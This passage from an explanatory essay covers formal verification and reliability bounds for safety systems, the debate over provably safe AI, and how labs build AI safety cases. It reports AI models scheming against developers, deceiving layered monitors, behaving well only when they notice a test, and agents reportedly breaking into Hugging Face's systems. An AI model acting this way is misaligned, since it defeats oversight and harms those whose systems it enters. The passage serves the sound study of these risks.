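- The demands are typical of normal operation. If an attacker can choose demands on which the main channel fails, pA is in effect 1 and the bound rises to 1 in 100.
- The assessor's doubts about the two numbers are unrelated.

The last assumption often fails. If the main channel fails a test, for example, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both:

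P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the bound from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. More proof work on the backup would hardly reduce it. Even if pB fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the bound would still be about 10 in a million. The engineers would do better to recheck the requirements that the two channels share.

The 1 in 100 figure is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often verified channels are imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, formally verified channel, depending on how much the analysis covered. If the proof about the backup is unfinished, the assessor needs some other reason to believe the unproved part is perfect. If the analysis finds a fault, the engineers can no longer claim the channel is perfect and have to replace it.

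In a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues allow the backup to be "quasi-perfect" rather than perfect, meaning it may contain a fault but would fail so rarely that the difference hardly matters in practice.

### The cost of stopping too often

A machine that stops at every uncertainty can become useless. Suppose the packing machine checks its door signal ten times a second, and electrical noise blocks one signal in a million. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 checks, so a controller that stopped at the first missing signal would stop needlessly about every three and a half shifts. But the safety case allows the controller 0.3 seconds, so it can wait for three missing signals in a row. If the losses are independent, this almost eliminates needless stops without weakening the safety claim.

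Often there is no such slack, and the designer has to weigh needless stops against missed dangers. Littlewood and Rushby do this by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its cost. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and a missed shutdown costs $10 million. With only a main channel that fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. With the backup and the bound of 11 in a million, the expected loss is at most $110 a year, a saving of about $890. If a needless shutdown costs $50,000, the backup is worth having only if it causes fewer than one every 56 years.

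Needless alarms also tempt people to switch a safeguard off. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers controlled the flow between the tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one the system chose could not send any. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time.

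Proving that each computer met its requirements would not have prevented the incident, because the rule for choosing the healthier computer was itself wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that a monitor check claims from the aircraft's safety case, such as how much fuel each tank must hold.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proofs are the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Passing tests would offer little reassurance, because a powerful AI system might find any flaw the testers missed. A proof covers every input, and people can check it even if they do not trust the system that produced it.

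*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general design with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

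Andrew Dickson raised five objections in 2024 in his essay *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*.

1. Proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only errors in the program. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.
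2. The most serious threats are too complicated to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm.
3. Nobody can collect the data such a model needs. A map of about one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.
4. AI may help to find proofs, but the harder work is building the models and specifications, and AI may become good at that only when it is already dangerous.
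5. A buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine on the table is the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door.

One critic, whose response appears with the essay, accused Dickson of attacking a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had given narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating the human body. Omohundro, answering similarly, wants a biosafety board to decide which DNA sequences are safe and a verified "gatekeeper" to ensure that the machine makes only those. He also argued that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable, and that every branch of engineering already has models good enough to design with.

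The gatekeeper turns a question about biology into a comparison of two strings of letters, and we can prove that a program makes that comparison correctly. But the proof would not rule out that the board chose badly, or that a customer could join two approved fragments into something dangerous. The machine would also refuse harmless new sequences, which many researchers order all the time, until the board had approved them. Dickson's fifth objection still applies, because the customer might tamper with the machine.

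Events since 2024 partly support both sides. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and it has done at least that. But when Signal's encryption was verified, people spent most of their effort on the specifications, as Dickson's fourth objection would suggest.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, criticised the programme in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks some papers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. If a proof relies on a model of the world, someone must also show that the model is accurate, and he would rather spend that time analysing the threats directly. He also doubts that AI would stay restricted to tools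 that only answer questions, because a user could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

Omohundro agrees that verifying large networks directly is probably impractical, so he puts the gatekeeper outside the network, where it checks only the proposed action and its proof. He responds to the last point by arguing that the AI system should accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. This would work for a circuit design, for example, but few of the requests people make to AI systems have a formal statement.

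A safety requirement can also be impossible to state precisely. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But another participant in the debate asked how anyone could state that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through ordinary requests. Proving this would require a description of every system the program might contact.

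The gatekeeper resembles Littlewood and Rushby's backup, since both put a small verified part around a large unverified one. But Littlewood and Rushby's bound assumes ordinary demands, and a hostile AI system would search for unusual ones. The large unverified part then adds no safety, and safety depends entirely on the chance that the gatekeeper or its specification has a flaw.

### Theorems that say nobody can certify alignment

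Several recent papers argue that certifying AI systems as aligned, meaning that they act as people intend, is impossible in general. One is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, which Gabriel Melo and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They assume that an AI system can be any program, and that alignment is a property of its outputs that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem then implies that no method can decide for every system whether it is aligned. To avoid this limit, Melo and his colleagues propose building systems from components already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

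Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Yao's preprint claims that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and describes a check of its main theorems in Lean as still in progress. It makes four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs.
- A system counts as safe only if no possible input leads to a catastrophe.
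- More errors never mean less risk.
- As systems become more capable, society tolerates ever fewer errors, with a limit of zero.

Yao concludes that deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, and that the time needed could exceed the age of the universe. If P ≠ NP, coNP-completeness means that no method is fast for every system, but it does not show that any particular system takes long to verify. For instance, a program that refuses every request is easy to verify.

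Another of Yao's results is that safe systems have "measure zero", which means that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. But engineers do not choose systems at random. Suppose a network controls a vehicle's speed, and a final step reduces any command above 100 kilometres per hour to 100. With that step in place, every possible network meets the requirement that the vehicle never receive a command above 100.

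Yao also describes an Enumeration Paradox, in which programmers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but would need that list to make the result safe. However, safety depends on only some of those rules, and these can sometimes be listed. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, which is why programmers train networks to play it, but a short program can block every illegal move. The paradox is a stronger objection when the safety requirement is something like "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to state in full.

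No method works for every system, but it doesn't follow that a particular system cannot be verified. The theorems show that every method fails on some system, but a different method may succeed on that one. Someone who designs a system and its proof together only needs a method that works for that system.

The theorems show that a sound certifier has to refuse some safe programs. If a certifier eventually approved every program that never prints 0, and no others, anyone could run it alongside a program until the approval arrived or a 0 appeared. That would settle whether the program ever prints 0, a question Turing proved undecidable. A regulator can still require a proof from every developer and refuse systems without one, but some of the refused systems will be safe.

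These theorems therefore don't show that any current language model is impossible to verify. The stronger evidence is that verifiers cannot handle models of that size and that nobody has a formula for most of what the models should do.

### How AI companies and institutes treat confidence

The first safety cases for AI had no proofs and relied mainly on tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests developers could argue that current systems are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous systems, they would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the systems will not use their abilities to cause harm. The argument that a system is not capable enough depends on an unfinished search, because testers who fail to get a dangerous result may not have tried the right method.

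In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could evade oversight and understand their own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming against its developers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Neither expresses its confidence as a probability.

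*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks, and notes that practitioners doubt whether anyone can reliably calculate an absolute probability for a whole safety case. Such a probability is hard to justify partly because the probabilities given to individual statements are usually guesses, and partly because pieces of evidence may fail together. Suppose an argument needs twenty statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. If they are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is about 82%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

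The UK AI Security Institute has worked on safety arguments that depend less on an AI being unable to cause harm. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched a safety case for an AI research assistant trained through debate. The case rests on four claims: that the assistant has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the assistant stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The last claim restricts the case to work where no single mistake would be a disaster. They present the sketch as a guide to open research problems, not as evidence that any existing system is safe.

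OpenAI took up safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

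According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model. They recommend attacking the company's own isolation measures to find gaps, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and tracking whether models notice they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, testers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

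OpenAI's guidelines also include refusal by default. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers review each safety case and any one can veto the run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule that was already in place in August. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

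OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. These measures are sensible, but they do not provide a bound like Littlewood and Rushby's, because none of the layers is simple enough for a credible claim of perfection, and a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive another. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore give false confidence. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in the newsletter thezvi, says that OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough but would greatly improve on current practice if the company fully implemented them.

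OpenAI has since proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said on 30 November that developers should not build more powerful systems until they demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI pointed out that its own pause in September had put it at a disadvantage against competitors, and argued that common standards would make it easier for companies to be cautious.
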